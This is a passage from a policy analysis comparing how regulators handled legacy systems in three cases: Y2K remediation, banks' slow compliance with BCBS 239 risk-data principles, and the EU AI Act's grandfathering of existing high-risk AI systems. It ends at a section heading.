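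By mid-December only eight of 6,175 mission-critical systems were unfinished, six at Defense and two at Justice, according to OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999). The unfinished systems were mainly administrative. Agencies had also finished more than 97 percent of their less important systems. In his final report cards, based on agencies' status in November, Congressman Stephen Horn gave the government a B+ overall, the Justice Department a D and the Treasury a C (Dat, *Horn issues final Y2K report cards, chastises agencies that still aren't ready*, 1999).

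#### What the percentages left out

An agency could improve its percentage without repairing anything, by deciding that a system was no longer critical. The Defense Department's list of critical systems fell from 3,695 in August 1997 to 2,915 about six months later. Government Executive (1998) found that the department had reclassified the missing 780. By March 1999 the list was down to 2,038.

Reclassification could have raised the government's overall figure considerably. About 5,630 systems were ready in March 1999, which is 92 percent of the 6,123 then on the list but only 66 percent of the 8,589 listed in 1997. The lower figure understates the agencies' progress, because they had retired some systems, repaired some of those they removed from the list, and listed others that were never critical. But reclassification worked rather like an exemption, since a reclassified system no longer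 had to meet the March target. Reclassifying a system did not fix its date fault, but agencies had repaired nearly all the less important systems by December.

Agencies' own reports could also be wrong. The health department reported that 54 of its Medicare contractors' systems were ready at the end of 1998. An independent reviewer then found problems so serious that, according to Dodaro, none of the 54 was ready. The department still had a year to fix the problems, which it would not have had if the first real check had come on 1 January 2000.

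The share of the government's critical systems that were ready rose from 21 percent in May 1997 to 99.9 percent in December 1999. This is good evidence that old, complex public systems do not always need decades to meet a new requirement, at least when the requirement is narrow and the government pays for the work. It is weaker evidence about what regulators prefer, because they could not have granted more time.

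### Where relief went instead

Congress could not give owners more time, but it could reduce their legal risks, including the risk of talking about the problem. A software company that told customers its product was ready might be sued if it was wrong, and competitors who compared test results worried about antitrust law. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited companies' liability for statements made in good faith and eased the antitrust concerns. Outsiders could then learn more about systems they had no power to inspect, and firms that started late could learn from others' mistakes.

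The Y2K Act of July 1999 limited lawsuits over the failures themselves. A plaintiff generally had to notify the defendant before suing. The defendant then had 30 days to reply and, if it offered to fix the problem, 60 more days to do so. The act capped punitive damages against small firms and generally made each defendant pay only for its own share of the harm. It did not restrict claims for personal injury, and it applied only to failures before 2003.

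Federal agencies also had to waive the civil penalty when the date fault caused a small business to break a federal rule for the first time. To qualify, the business had to have made a good-faith effort to prevent the failure and acted promptly to correct it. The waiver did not apply if the violation caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public health or safety.

Kaplow argues that relief from new laws encourages risky investment, and lower penalties can similarly weaken the incentive to prepare. The good-faith condition reduced that danger because a firm that did nothing could not rely on the waiver. By contrast, a coal plant's owner kept its exemption without having to show any effort to reduce pollution.

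#### A repair that postponed the fault

Programmers gave themselves more time by using windowing, which adds a rule for guessing the century instead of expanding every stored year to four digits. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Special Report on FDIC's Year 2000 Efforts* (2000) describes how the FDIC used windowing in many of its own programs. In the report's example, a program reads 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999, and 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049. This rule gives the correct age for the 1985 loan, 2000 − 1985 = 15 years.

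The rule stops working in the pivot year, in this case 2050. The program will then read 50 as 1950 and calculate that a loan made in 2040 is −90 years old. Windowing also fails immediately for data that span more than a century, and a badly chosen pivot can cause errors sooner. With a pivot of 50, the program would read a customer's birth year of 1935 as 2035. Two linked systems with different pivots can also disagree, with one reading 40 as 1940 and the other as 2040.

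Windowing resembles a transition exemption with an end date, except that the programmer sets the date and the owner may not know it. The inspector general therefore advised the FDIC to record which programs used the method and when it would stop working in each. Without that record, a later owner would have to search the code again.

Some organisations abroad used the cruder method of setting their computers' clocks back. The Senate Special Committee found that this let them claim for a while that they were ready, but did not fix the fault. It concluded that most repairs outside the United States were of this kind and would eventually need permanent replacements.

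### Costs and recorded failures

In November 1997, federal agencies expected to spend $3.9 billion on the problem. By December 1999 their estimate had risen to $8.38 billion, excluding upgrades they would have made anyway and the federal share of the cost of state systems. The Commerce Department put total American spending at about $100 billion, while the consultancy Gartner estimated $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates included $320 billion and $500 billion. These totals are rough, partly because organisations counted costs differently.

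Hundreds of failures followed, most of them small and soon corrected. A bank's date problem delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. A military intelligence satellite system failed at its ground station shortly after midnight Greenwich time. Seven of the eight dispatch servers used by the Navajo Nation's police failed, and officers worked manually until 19 January. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down after reading the date as 1 January 1900. Abroad, a court system in the Italian city of Bari erased its data for 1999, and a boiler pump failure in the Russian far east left 8,900 people without heat.

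The Senate committee compiled these cases from public and private sources, including news reports, but could not verify each one or confirm that the date fault had caused it. Repairs caused some of the failures. In one Florida county, changes intended to fix the date problem produced incorrect utility bills, and 20,000 customers received their bills a month late.

### Whether the effort was worth it

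Because so little went wrong, some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, and others that the repairs had worked. The committee took the second view and judged the spending necessary. It was not neutral, since it had spent almost two years urging everyone to prepare, but its report also contains much of the evidence against its conclusion.

The best evidence that the repairs were needed comes from organisations that skipped them. Some merchants did not install a free update to their CyberCash payment software, and their customers' cards were charged twice. A small trucking firm in Portland lost access to its accounts because it had not updated its accounting software. The Medicare review also found serious problems in systems that their operators had declared ready. Errors like these in systems that handle pensions, tax or bank balances could have affected millions of people.

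However, Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per person than the United States and had no major disruption either. The committee replied that those countries had fewer and simpler computer systems, and that late starters could use tools and experience that Americans had already paid for. Many also had staff ready to switch to manual operation. These explanations are plausible, but the last two suggest that a later, cheaper effort could have worked for many organisations.

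Underreporting makes the international comparison less reliable. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Brazil, reported no incidents on the official website of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But a faulty payroll is much easier to hide than a national power cut, so the absence of major disasters abroad is still informative.

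The case that year 2000 work was excessive is strongest for embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001 percent, or 10 failures in a million chips instead of at least 20,000. Owners could not have known this without testing, but better early sampling might have spared them checking so much equipment individually.

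The evidence therefore supports repairing the software behind important services, but it does not show that all the spending was necessary. Nobody compared similar organisations that had spent different amounts, so the value of the last few billion dollars is unknown. Some of the money paid for new equipment that owners would have bought later anyway, and for inventories and documentation that made their systems easier to audit. The improvements in auditability did not always last, and years later most of the world's largest banks missed a deadline for modernising the systems that hold their risk data.

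## Bank risk data and the rule that most banks missed

In January 2013, bank supervisors gave the world's largest banks three years to develop the ability to add up their risks quickly and accurately. Only one of 30 met the deadline, and supervisors seldom punished the others. The rule had no exemption for old computer systems, so supervisors were tolerating non-compliance.

The rule comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards. The Committee cannot enforce its standards, and national authorities decide how to apply them. Bankers usually call the rule BCBS 239, after its publication number.

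### What the principles require

During the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks could not quickly work out how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower, industry or country got into trouble. In response, the Basel Committee published *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), which set out eleven principles for banks and three for supervisors. Under these principles, a bank should capture all its important risks, including those off its balance sheet. It should identify each customer consistently across the whole group, add up the figures largely automatically, and be able to produce new totals at short notice in a crisis.

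Banks that regulators had named as globally important in 2011 or 2012 had until January 2016 to comply. Banks named later had three years from the date they were named. A footnote allowed national supervisors "some degree of flexibility" over the 2016 deadline in exceptional circumstances, such as an outsourcing contract that ran past it, but the age of a bank's systems did not count as a reason.

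### Adding up one borrower

Suppose a bank will risk no more than €1 billion on any one group of companies, and wants to know its exposure to an invented car maker, Halden Motors.

| System | Customer as recorded | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, Frankfurt | Halden Motors AG | €400 million |
| Credit lines, New York | Halden Mtrs Inc. | €200 million, promised but not yet borrowed |
| Derivatives, London | Customer 77418 | €150 million at yesterday's prices |
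| Bonds, Paris | Norvik Parts SA | €300 million |

The total is €1.05 billion, which is over the limit. A search for "Halden Motors" finds only €400 million. An analyst who recognises the abbreviation and the customer number gets to €750 million, which is within the limit. Only someone who knows that Halden bought Norvik last year will find the rest. Double counting can cause the opposite error. If Frankfurt and London had both recorded the same €100 million, the true total would be €950 million, within the limit.

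Staff need a day or two to sort this out by hand for one borrower, so they cannot do it for thousands on the morning a large borrower fails.

An outside auditor has a harder job than the analyst, because the auditor sees a reported total of €750 million and has no correct figure to compare it with. Tracing each amount back to its origin, which bankers call establishing its data lineage, will not reveal the mistake, because all three amounts in the total are right. The total is wrong because it omits the Norvik bond, and nothing in the Paris system connects the name Norvik with Halden. Year 2000 repairs were easier to test in this respect, because everyone agreed what the right date was.

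Supervisors can hold a fire drill, in which they ask a bank at short notice for, say, its total exposure to a list of countries. A bank that needs three weeks to answer has clearly failed, but an answer that arrives within an hour may still be wrong. The wording of the principles also lets reasonable people disagree about whether a bank's data are "materially complete".

### A decade of progress reports

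In the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2013), ten of the 30 banks said they would miss the deadline, mainly because of large computer projects that would take several years. Many were relying on extensive manual work in the meantime. The Committee surveyed the banks again for its *Second progress report on banks' adoption of risk data aggregation principles* (2015) and *Third progress report on banks' adoption of risk data aggregation principles* (2015), the last of which came out a few weeks before the deadline.

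From 2017 the reports used supervisors' assessments instead of the banks' own.

| Report | Period assessed | Banks assessed | Fully compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 2016 | 30 | 1 |
| June 2018 | 2017 | 30 | 3 |
| April 2020 | End of 2018 | 34 | 0 |
| November 2023 | June 2022 | 31 | 2 |

The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2017) called banks' compliance "unsatisfactory". The Basel Committee (2018) found that most banks had made marginal progress at best and that many had pushed back their expected compliance dates. Risk.net's *Banks struggle with BCBS 239 implementation* reports that three banks were compliant that year.

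All three had lost that status by the next assessment. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020) attributes the downgrades partly to deeper analysis and to banks widening the scope of their projects. Average marks rose that year, although no bank was fully compliant.

To comply fully, a bank needs the top mark of 4 on all eleven principles. By 2022 most banks had at least a 3 on most principles, meaning that only minor work remained on those. But progress had nearly stopped. Kutler (2026), in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*, cites a calculation by the consultancy PwC that the average mark rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. On some principles it fell. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) notes that some supervisors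 had begun to inspect more closely and that the pandemic had exposed hidden weaknesses, so a lower mark might not mean that a bank's data had got worse.

The banks' timetables proved unreliable too. In the 2020 report, 29 of the 34 banks were expected to comply by the end of 2021. Six months after that date, supervisors judged two of 31 banks fully compliant. Years earlier, some banks had declared themselves fully compliant while running long programmes to repair serious faults in their data. Most of these banks had read the principles narrowly and regarded the faults as a separate problem.

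The Basel Committee's latest publication on the subject, the January 2026 newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, gives no count. It states that tracing data to its origin is still difficult, partly because of old systems, and that the newsletter sets no new expectations. Kutler calls it "a friendly reminder".

### How supervisors responded

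Under the 2013 principles, supervisors could order an outside review, make a bank hold more capital, limit its growth or delay an acquisition until its data were good enough. Ten years later, the Basel Committee found that supervisors mostly sent follow-up letters and told banks to commission independent reviews. They had used capital requirements and restrictions on business "only very rarely", and the Committee urged them to consider such measures where serious faults had lasted for years.

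In some countries, the authorities had never written the principles into national law, so supervisors had no specific rule to enforce. "Tolerated non-compliance" fits those countries only loosely, because their banks had missed an international standard that the authorities supported but did not strictly require.

#### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's most important banks, began a review of 25 banks in 2016 and found that none fully followed the principles. Many took 40 working days or more to produce a monthly risk report, by which time the next month had ended. In 2019 the ECB wrote to all the banks it directly supervises, urging substantial improvements. In its 2023 assessments, risk data still received the worst marks of any part of banks' internal governance.

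The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) concluded that progress had been "generally insufficient". The guide adds no legal requirements but explains how the ECB applies existing law on bank governance. Under the guide, banks should make one or two members of their management responsible for the work, keep a register of known data faults with deadlines for fixing them, and trace important figures back to where staff first entered them. The ECB also considers a monthly or quarterly report too slow for managers to act on if it takes more than 20 working days to produce in normal conditions.

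Several of these expectations are much easier to check than the principles behind them. An inspector who could never recalculate a bank's exposure to every borrower can still count working days, read the register and ask who is in charge. A bank might pass all of these checks and still miss the Norvik bond, but it would have less excuse for not looking for it.

Under the guide, banks that miss their deadlines can face sanctions, extra capital requirements and, in severe cases, the removal of managers or directors. Since then, the ECB has mainly used inspections and follow-up. The law firm A&L Goodbody reports that the ECB's plans for 2026 to 2028 include targeted inspections of banks' risk data and of severe faults found earlier. PwC Legal expects banks with gaps in their risk data to face earlier inspections, tighter deadlines and faster escalation.

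#### Citigroup

American regulators went further with Citigroup. In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Citibank $400 million over long-standing failures in risk management, data governance and internal controls. The OCC ordered the bank to fix these failures and to get the agency's approval before any significant acquisition, and reserved the right to demand changes in senior management and on the board. The Federal Reserve issued a separate order to the parent company. Both agencies relied on American banking law, not directly on BCBS 239, but Citigroup's data problems were of the kind the BCBS 239 principles address.

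In July 2024 the two agencies found that the group had made too little progress, especially on data quality. The OCC fined it another $75 million and the Federal Reserve $60.6 million. The OCC also amended its order to require Citibank to show that it was devoting enough resources to the fixes. It withdrew that amendment in December 2025 but left the 2020 order in force.

The 2024 fines came to $135.6 million, about five days' worth of the group's $9.2 billion profit in 2023. A penalty of that size gives a bank little financial reason to hurry a repair that costs far more. The limit on acquisitions probably mattered more, because it restricted the bank until the work was finished.

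### What went wrong at TSB

Supervisors have good reason to be wary of rushing a bank to change its systems. TSB, a British bank, had separated from Lloyds Banking Group but still ran on Lloyds' computers. Its Spanish owner, Sabadell, had its own technology company build a new platform, and TSB moved to it over a weekend in April 2018.

The customer data arrived intact, but the platform began to fail as soon as people used it. The problems affected a large share of TSB's 5.2 million customers, across every branch and telephone, online and mobile banking. Up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts online, and some customers could see other people's details. TSB did not return to normal until December.

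The failure cost TSB about £330 million in 2018, and the bank paid customers £32.7 million in compensation. In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority fined it £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620.

Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB's board hired to investigate, reported in 2019 that the bank had chosen a completion date before establishing how long the work would take. The technology company had also tested the platform under load at only one of its two data centres. A supervisor who imposes a firm date on a bank that is not ready could encourage the same mistakes and leave customers without access to their accounts, which is usually more harmful than a poor risk report.

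However, TSB replaced the systems that hold accounts and make payments, which BCBS 239 does not require. A bank can leave those systems running, copy their data into a central store and produce the old and new risk reports side by side until they agree. If the new report fails, managers still have the old one. The risk is greater where the old system does not record something the bank needs, such as a customer's parent company, because programmers then have to alter the system itself.

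TSB's experience is therefore a good reason to do the work in stages and test it thoroughly, but a much weaker reason to let a bank go ten years without finishing. Supervisors can set a deadline for each stage, as American supervisors did before 2000.

### What happens to the repair while a bank waits

While a bank postpones the work, it buys competitors, launches products and adds systems, and the staff who understand its oldest programs retire. The Basel Committee reported that mergers had made it harder to build consistent systems across a banking group. Three years later it found that many banks had widened their projects to cover more subsidiaries, new kinds of risk and other types of report, which delayed completion further.

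The number of links between systems can grow faster than the number of systems. If each of n systems might exchange data with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so 20 systems have up to 190. A merger that adds five systems raises the maximum to 300, so 25 percent more systems can mean 58 percent more links to check. Real banks connect only some of their systems, but a merger still tends to bring in duplicate customers under different names.

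Delay can also save money, because the bank can use the funds for something else in the meantime. Suppose a repair costs €1 billion today and the bank discounts future costs at 7 percent a year. If the repair gets 5 percent more expensive each year, doing it next year costs €1.05 billion, which is worth about €981 million today. Waiting therefore saves about €19 million, but the bank still loses overall if poor data cause more than that in expected losses during the year. If the cost of the repair grows faster than 7 percent a year, waiting loses money even if the poor data do no harm.

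Nobody has published good figures for either side of that comparison. The ECB notes that banks rarely keep systematic records of the losses their poor data cause. The price of a repair, however, appears in next year's budget. A board that looks only at recorded costs will usually prefer to wait, whether or not waiting is cheaper.

Better tools could eventually justify some of the delay. In January 2026 the Basel Committee described banks' use of AI for this work as promising but at an early stage. AI systems can read and rewrite old code much faster than people, which should lower the cost of repairs. They may also suggest that Norvik belongs to Halden, but the bank would still have to confirm it with a reliable source. But a bank that postponed the work in 2016 could not have been counting on these tools, because they did not yet exist.

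The Basel Committee found that banks' programmes were "often underfunded, limited in scope" and short of attention from boards and senior managers, which suggests that many banks were not waiting for technology. Banks had also failed to assess fully how their computer projects depended on one another. Supervisors had sent letters for years without imposing penalties, and this probably made it easier for boards to spend their money elsewhere.

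### Why supervisors were lenient

Supervisors graded the banks themselves, and the Committee published the totals, so they can hardly have been lenient because they didn't know which banks were failing. For the ECB, the basic finding was as clear in 2016 as in 2024.

The difficulty of auditing mattered less directly. A supervisor who cannot verify a bank's total exposure also struggles to say how much work remains, whether the bank's timetable is honest, or what would count as finished. This makes it hard to set a firm deadline or defend a penalty. The ECB acted more firmly when the requirement was easier to check, as with completing a climate risk assessment. According to Mondaq's *ECB climate related enforcement*, in November 2025 the ECB imposed its first publicly disclosed climate-related penalty, which grew daily, on a bank that had not completed this assessment within four months. But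 an assessment also costs far less to produce than a new data system, so this comparison does not separate the effect of audit difficulty from the effect of compliance cost.

Fear of disruption explains why supervisors did not force banks to replace their systems quickly, especially after TSB. The failure of one of these banks could damage the whole financial system, and restrictions on a bank's business can worry investors and depositors. But this fear does not explain why supervisors so rarely used fines and modest capital requirements, since neither requires a bank to switch anything off. Citigroup, for example, kept serving its customers after paying a $400 million fine.

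The expense, time and complexity of retrofitting best explain the early leniency. Banks gave these reasons in 2013, before they had missed any deadline. In 2018 the Basel Committee accepted that the delays were due mainly to "the complexity and interdependence of IT improvement projects", and advised banks to keep to the plans they had agreed with their supervisors. Three years was probably too little time for many banks.

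Cost becomes a less convincing excuse over time, particularly for banks that underfunded the work. By 2022 most banks had missed the deadline by more than six years, and supervisors still relied mainly on letters. Habit may be part of the reason, since American bank supervisors had also relied mostly on mild measures before 2000. That approach worked when banks knew their own software would fail on a fixed date, but a bank that missed the BCBS 239 deadline could keep operating as usual.

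## High-risk AI and government databases under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act exempts many existing systems by law, whereas banks with old computer systems had no legal exemption from BCBS 239 and depended on lenient supervisors. Under Article 111, AI in the EU's own border and police databases must comply by the end of 2030, but a private company's existing hiring or credit software can stay exempt unless its design changes significantly.

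The exemptions matter most for high-risk systems. Their providers, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. Before a system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against these requirements. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself.

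### Different terms for public and private systems

Article 111(1) gives AI components of the EU's large databases on borders, visas, asylum and crime until 31 December 2030 to comply if they enter service before 2 August 2027. These databases include the Schengen Information System, where police and border guards look up wanted people and stolen property, and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. In the meantime, the evaluations that each database's own law requires must take the AI Act's requirements into account.

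Article 111(2) covers other high-risk systems that reach the market or enter service before the high-risk duties begin. The act applies to them only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore creates three sets of terms:

| Existing system | Does a significant design change end the exemption? | Latest date to comply |
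|---|---|---|
| AI in the EU's large databases | The paragraph has no such clause | 31 December 2030 |
| Other high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Yes | 2 August 2030 |
| All other high-risk systems | Yes | None |

If a city's welfare office started using AI in 2025 to decide who qualifies for benefits, the office and its supplier have until August 2030 to comply with the Act's high-risk rules. A private bank that started using AI that year to decide who gets a loan may never have to comply, although wrongly refusing someone a loan or benefits can do serious harm.

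*Recital 177*, a passage from the act's explanatory introduction on the European Commission's website, gives the reasons. The act exempts existing systems to provide legal certainty, allow time to adapt, keep systems in use and avoid disrupting the market. The exemption for public systems has an end date "on an exceptional basis and in light of public accountability", which the recital does not explain further. Lawmakers may have wanted an end date because people cannot choose another border guard or welfare office the way they can choose another bank. A government also looks bad if it regulates private companies but permanently exempts itself.

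None of these reasons is about how hard the systems are to audit. Hiring tools have the longer legal exemption, although an outsider would probably find them easier to examine than AI in a police database, since any employer can buy and test one. Even after border and police systems comply, their entries in the EU's register of high-risk AI will sit in a section closed to the public. The databases are also state-run, expensive to alter and indispensable to the officials who use them, so those traits do not explain the hiring tools' longer exemption either.

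The ranking could change in practice, because Article 111(1) lets the databases' operators modify their AI without losing the exemption. If a vendor significantly changes its hiring tool in June 2029, its exemption will end 18 months after the rules start. AI in the visa database could be changed just as much on the same day and remain exempt until the end of 2030.

Enforcement may also be weaker for public bodies, so some welfare offices may not comply by the legal deadline. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, and Konisky and Teodoro found that American regulators were more lenient towards public polluters than private ones.

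### How the databases lost their open-ended exemption

In April 2021 the Commission proposed much better terms for the databases. The act would not have applied to their AI at all if it entered service within a year of the act's start. This exemption would have ended only if a change in the law behind a database led to a significant change in the AI's design or purpose. Private high-risk systems would also have had an open-ended exemption, and the proposal set no separate date for public authorities.

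The EU's data protection authorities objected in 2021 to exempting systems already on the market, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final 2024 act set 2030 deadlines for government systems but left the exemption for private systems open-ended.

The 2021 text fits the idea that old, complex, state-run systems get the longest relief, but the final act does not. The databases did not become easier to audit between 2021 and 2024, so the text more likely changed because lawmakers changed their view of what was acceptable.

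The act fully excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A private contractor running face recognition solely for an intelligence service is therefore outside the act, but the act does apply if the police use the same software to look for shoplifters.

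The national security exclusion is broader than any exemption in Article 111 because it also covers future systems. Intelligence systems are among the hardest for outsiders to audit, but a simpler explanation for the exclusion is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The article containing the exclusion also preserves their powers in that area.

### Why the EU postponed the rules

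The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) suggested delaying both because the national authorities, outside assessors and technical standards were not ready. A provider could try to comply without the standards, but it would have to decide for itself what counted as an adequate accuracy test, for example, and might have to redo the work once the standards appeared.

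The shortage of outside assessors matters less for hiring tools, which providers assess themselves, than for medical devices. The lack of standards affects both, because a provider checking its own product also needs to know what counts as a pass.

The Commission wanted the start date to depend on whether enough standards and guidance were available. Once it confirmed that they were, the duties would have begun six months later for the listed uses and twelve months later for products. Without that confirmation, they would have begun on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Parliament and the member states removed this condition and kept only the two dates, so the duties will begin then even if some standards are still missing.

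The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, issued a joint opinion in January 2026. They accepted that some of the reasons for delay were at least partly objective, according to a summary by ANSPDCP, Romania's data protection authority. But in their press release (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), they expressed concern about postponing core provisions while AI was developing so quickly, and asked lawmakers to consider the original timetable.

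Parliament passed the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. They took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for the listed uses would have begun.

Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the act too demanding, was not satisfied either. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

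### A delay that adds permanent exemptions

The original Article 111(2) exempted systems that reached the market before 2 August 2026. When lawmakers postponed the duties, they also moved this cut-off to the date the duties start, although they could have left it unchanged.

| | Original act | After the July 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
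| Cut-off date for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Public authorities must comply | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Their time to comply after the duties begin | 4 years | 2 years and 8 months |
| Database AI must comply | 31 December 2030 | 31 December 2030 |
| Its time to comply after the duties begin | Nearly 4 years and 5 months | Just under 3 years and 1 month |

Under the original act, a credit-scoring system launched on 1 March 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. It is now exempt indefinitely, unless its provider significantly changes the design after 2 December 2027. Every system launched during the sixteen-month delay can keep its exemption in the same way, even after the missing standards arrive.

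The delay also exempts more public systems, although the exemption now ends sooner after the rules start. A welfare tool launched in March 2027 would originally have had to comply immediately, but now has almost three and a half years to do so.

The Commission did not acknowledge this effect in its proposal. It expected the amendments not to change the act's impact on fundamental rights, because they would not affect the scope of the AI systems covered. But the law firm Abreu Advogados noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the proposal extended the grandfathering clause to December 2027. The Commission also did no impact assessment, because it regarded the amendments as technical. It estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million, but did not estimate how many systems would gain an exemption.

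The difficulty of auditing therefore affected the permanent exemption indirectly. The lack of agreed standards helped delay the rules for everyone, and lawmakers had tied the exemption's cut-off date to the rules' start date, so the delay also enlarged the exemption, which existed for other reasons.

A fixed cut-off would have been workable. The original act set a cut-off of August 2026 for AI in regulated products, although the duties would not begin until August 2027. A product launched between those dates would have had to comply when the duties began. An early cut-off would also be fair to investors, since anyone launching a system in late 2027 will have known about the act for more than three years. Providers could argue that they knew the law but not the standards. That is a good reason to give them time after the standards appear, but not to grant an exemption without an end date.

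#### An unclear cut-off date

The amended article exempts systems that reached the market before "the date of application of Chapter III", but Chapter III has no single date of application. Its main duties start in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. Other parts, including the rules on the bodies that carry out assessments, started earlier.

The wording matters for a medical device that first goes on sale in March 2028. If the cut-off is December 2027 for every system, the device must comply when the product rules begin in August 2028. If the cut-off for each category is the date its own duties begin, the device is exempt. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* adopts the second reading. Recital 39 of the amending law supports it by describing systems sold before the "relevant provisions" apply. On that reading, the cut-off for products moved two years later,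 even though their duties moved only one year later.

### How one sale can exempt thousands of later ones

Recital 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out the rule that exempts a whole type and model. The exemption depends on the date when the provider first sold one unit or somebody first put one into service. The Commission's 2025 proposal included the same rule.

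A hypothetical hiring tool called Kestrel ranks job applicants by reading their CVs. The vendor sells the first copy to a Dutch bakery chain on 15 November 2027, seventeen days before the duties begin. Over the next four years, it sells the same version to 1,200 other employers. All 1,201 copies are exempt, although only one existed at the cut-off date. If each employer uses Kestrel to rank 2,000 applicants a year, the exempt copies will eventually rank about 2.4 million applications a year.

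A competitor that launches a very similar tool in January 2028 has to document its design, examine its training data for bias, build in human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before its first sale. An employer choosing between the two tools in 2031 could find Kestrel cheaper partly because its vendor has done none of this. The employer can still buy Kestrel under its exemption, whereas a bank cannot buy new cash machines that are exempt.

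Exempting a whole model has some logic. A manufacturer that has designed and tested a medical scanner would otherwise have to stop production on the cut-off date, even if new scanners were identical to earlier ones. Hospitals would also have to maintain two versions. But producing another copy of Kestrel costs almost nothing, so its vendor would lose much less from a rule that exempted only existing customers.

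The legal basis for the rule is weaker than its practical importance suggests. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding, and Article 111(2) mentions only "systems", not types and models. The act also does not define a type and model of AI system. If Kestrel ran on the vendor's own servers, with all customers using one continually maintained program, it would be hard to say what a "unit" was, or whether two customers with different settings had the same model.

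If the vendor also markets Kestrel to city councils, the version intended for them has to comply by August 2030. The article leaves unclear whether the vendor may keep selling the old version to private employers after that. If maintaining two versions is expensive, the vendor could sell the compliant version to private customers as well.

### When an update ends the exemption

Kestrel's exemption lasts only until its design changes significantly. The 2024 recital equates a "significant change" with a "substantial modification". The act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

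This definition suits systems that have already passed an assessment. An exempt system may never have had one, so there may be no record of which changes the provider foresaw. It may also never have complied, so it is unclear how an update could affect its compliance. CERRE identifies a similar gap for general-purpose AI systems, which also lack an initial assessment to compare changes against.

Read literally, the definition could make every update to Kestrel unforeseen, because there was no assessment in which to foresee it. It could also mean that no technical update was significant, because there was no existing compliance for it to affect. Neither result is sensible, so an authority would more likely ask whether the update changed the tool's risks compared with the version on sale at the cut-off date. It would need to know how that version behaved, but the act did not require the vendor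 to keep records showing this.

CERRE discusses a retailer whose hiring tool ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance and attendance data, and adds software that analyses applicants' videos. Together, these changes would probably count as a substantial modification. CERRE finds several smaller changes harder to classify:

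- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, without altering the software.
- It retrains the model on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts results between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, which significantly changes its accuracy.

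The most important change for Kestrel is replacing the underlying model. Vendors of such tools often depend on another company's language model, and that company may withdraw an old version after a year or two. If the replacement counts as a significant change, Kestrel's open-ended exemption could end soon after the rules begin. If it counts as maintenance, Kestrel could keep the exemption through repeated replacements, even when little of the 2027 tool remained, much as owners rebuilt exempt coal plants one repair at a time.

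Another problem is that Article 111(2) mentions only changes in design, while the 2024 recital also mentions changes in intended purpose. If a company starts using Kestrel to select employees for redundancy without altering the software, it has plainly changed the system's purpose but arguably not its design.

Some systems change without anyone editing their code. A tool that learns from recruiters' decisions, for example, may rank applicants differently after a year. For an assessed system, such drift does not count as a substantial modification if the provider described it in advance and it stays within the limits set, but an exempt system has no such description.

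Linked systems create a similar difficulty. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's surgical risk and another to warn nurses when a patient's condition deteriorates. The warning system uses the risk score to set the sensitivity of its alarms. An update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients could therefore make the alarms less reliable, even though nobody has changed the warning system. If the warning system were exempt, it would remain exempt.

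#### Who pays for a significant change

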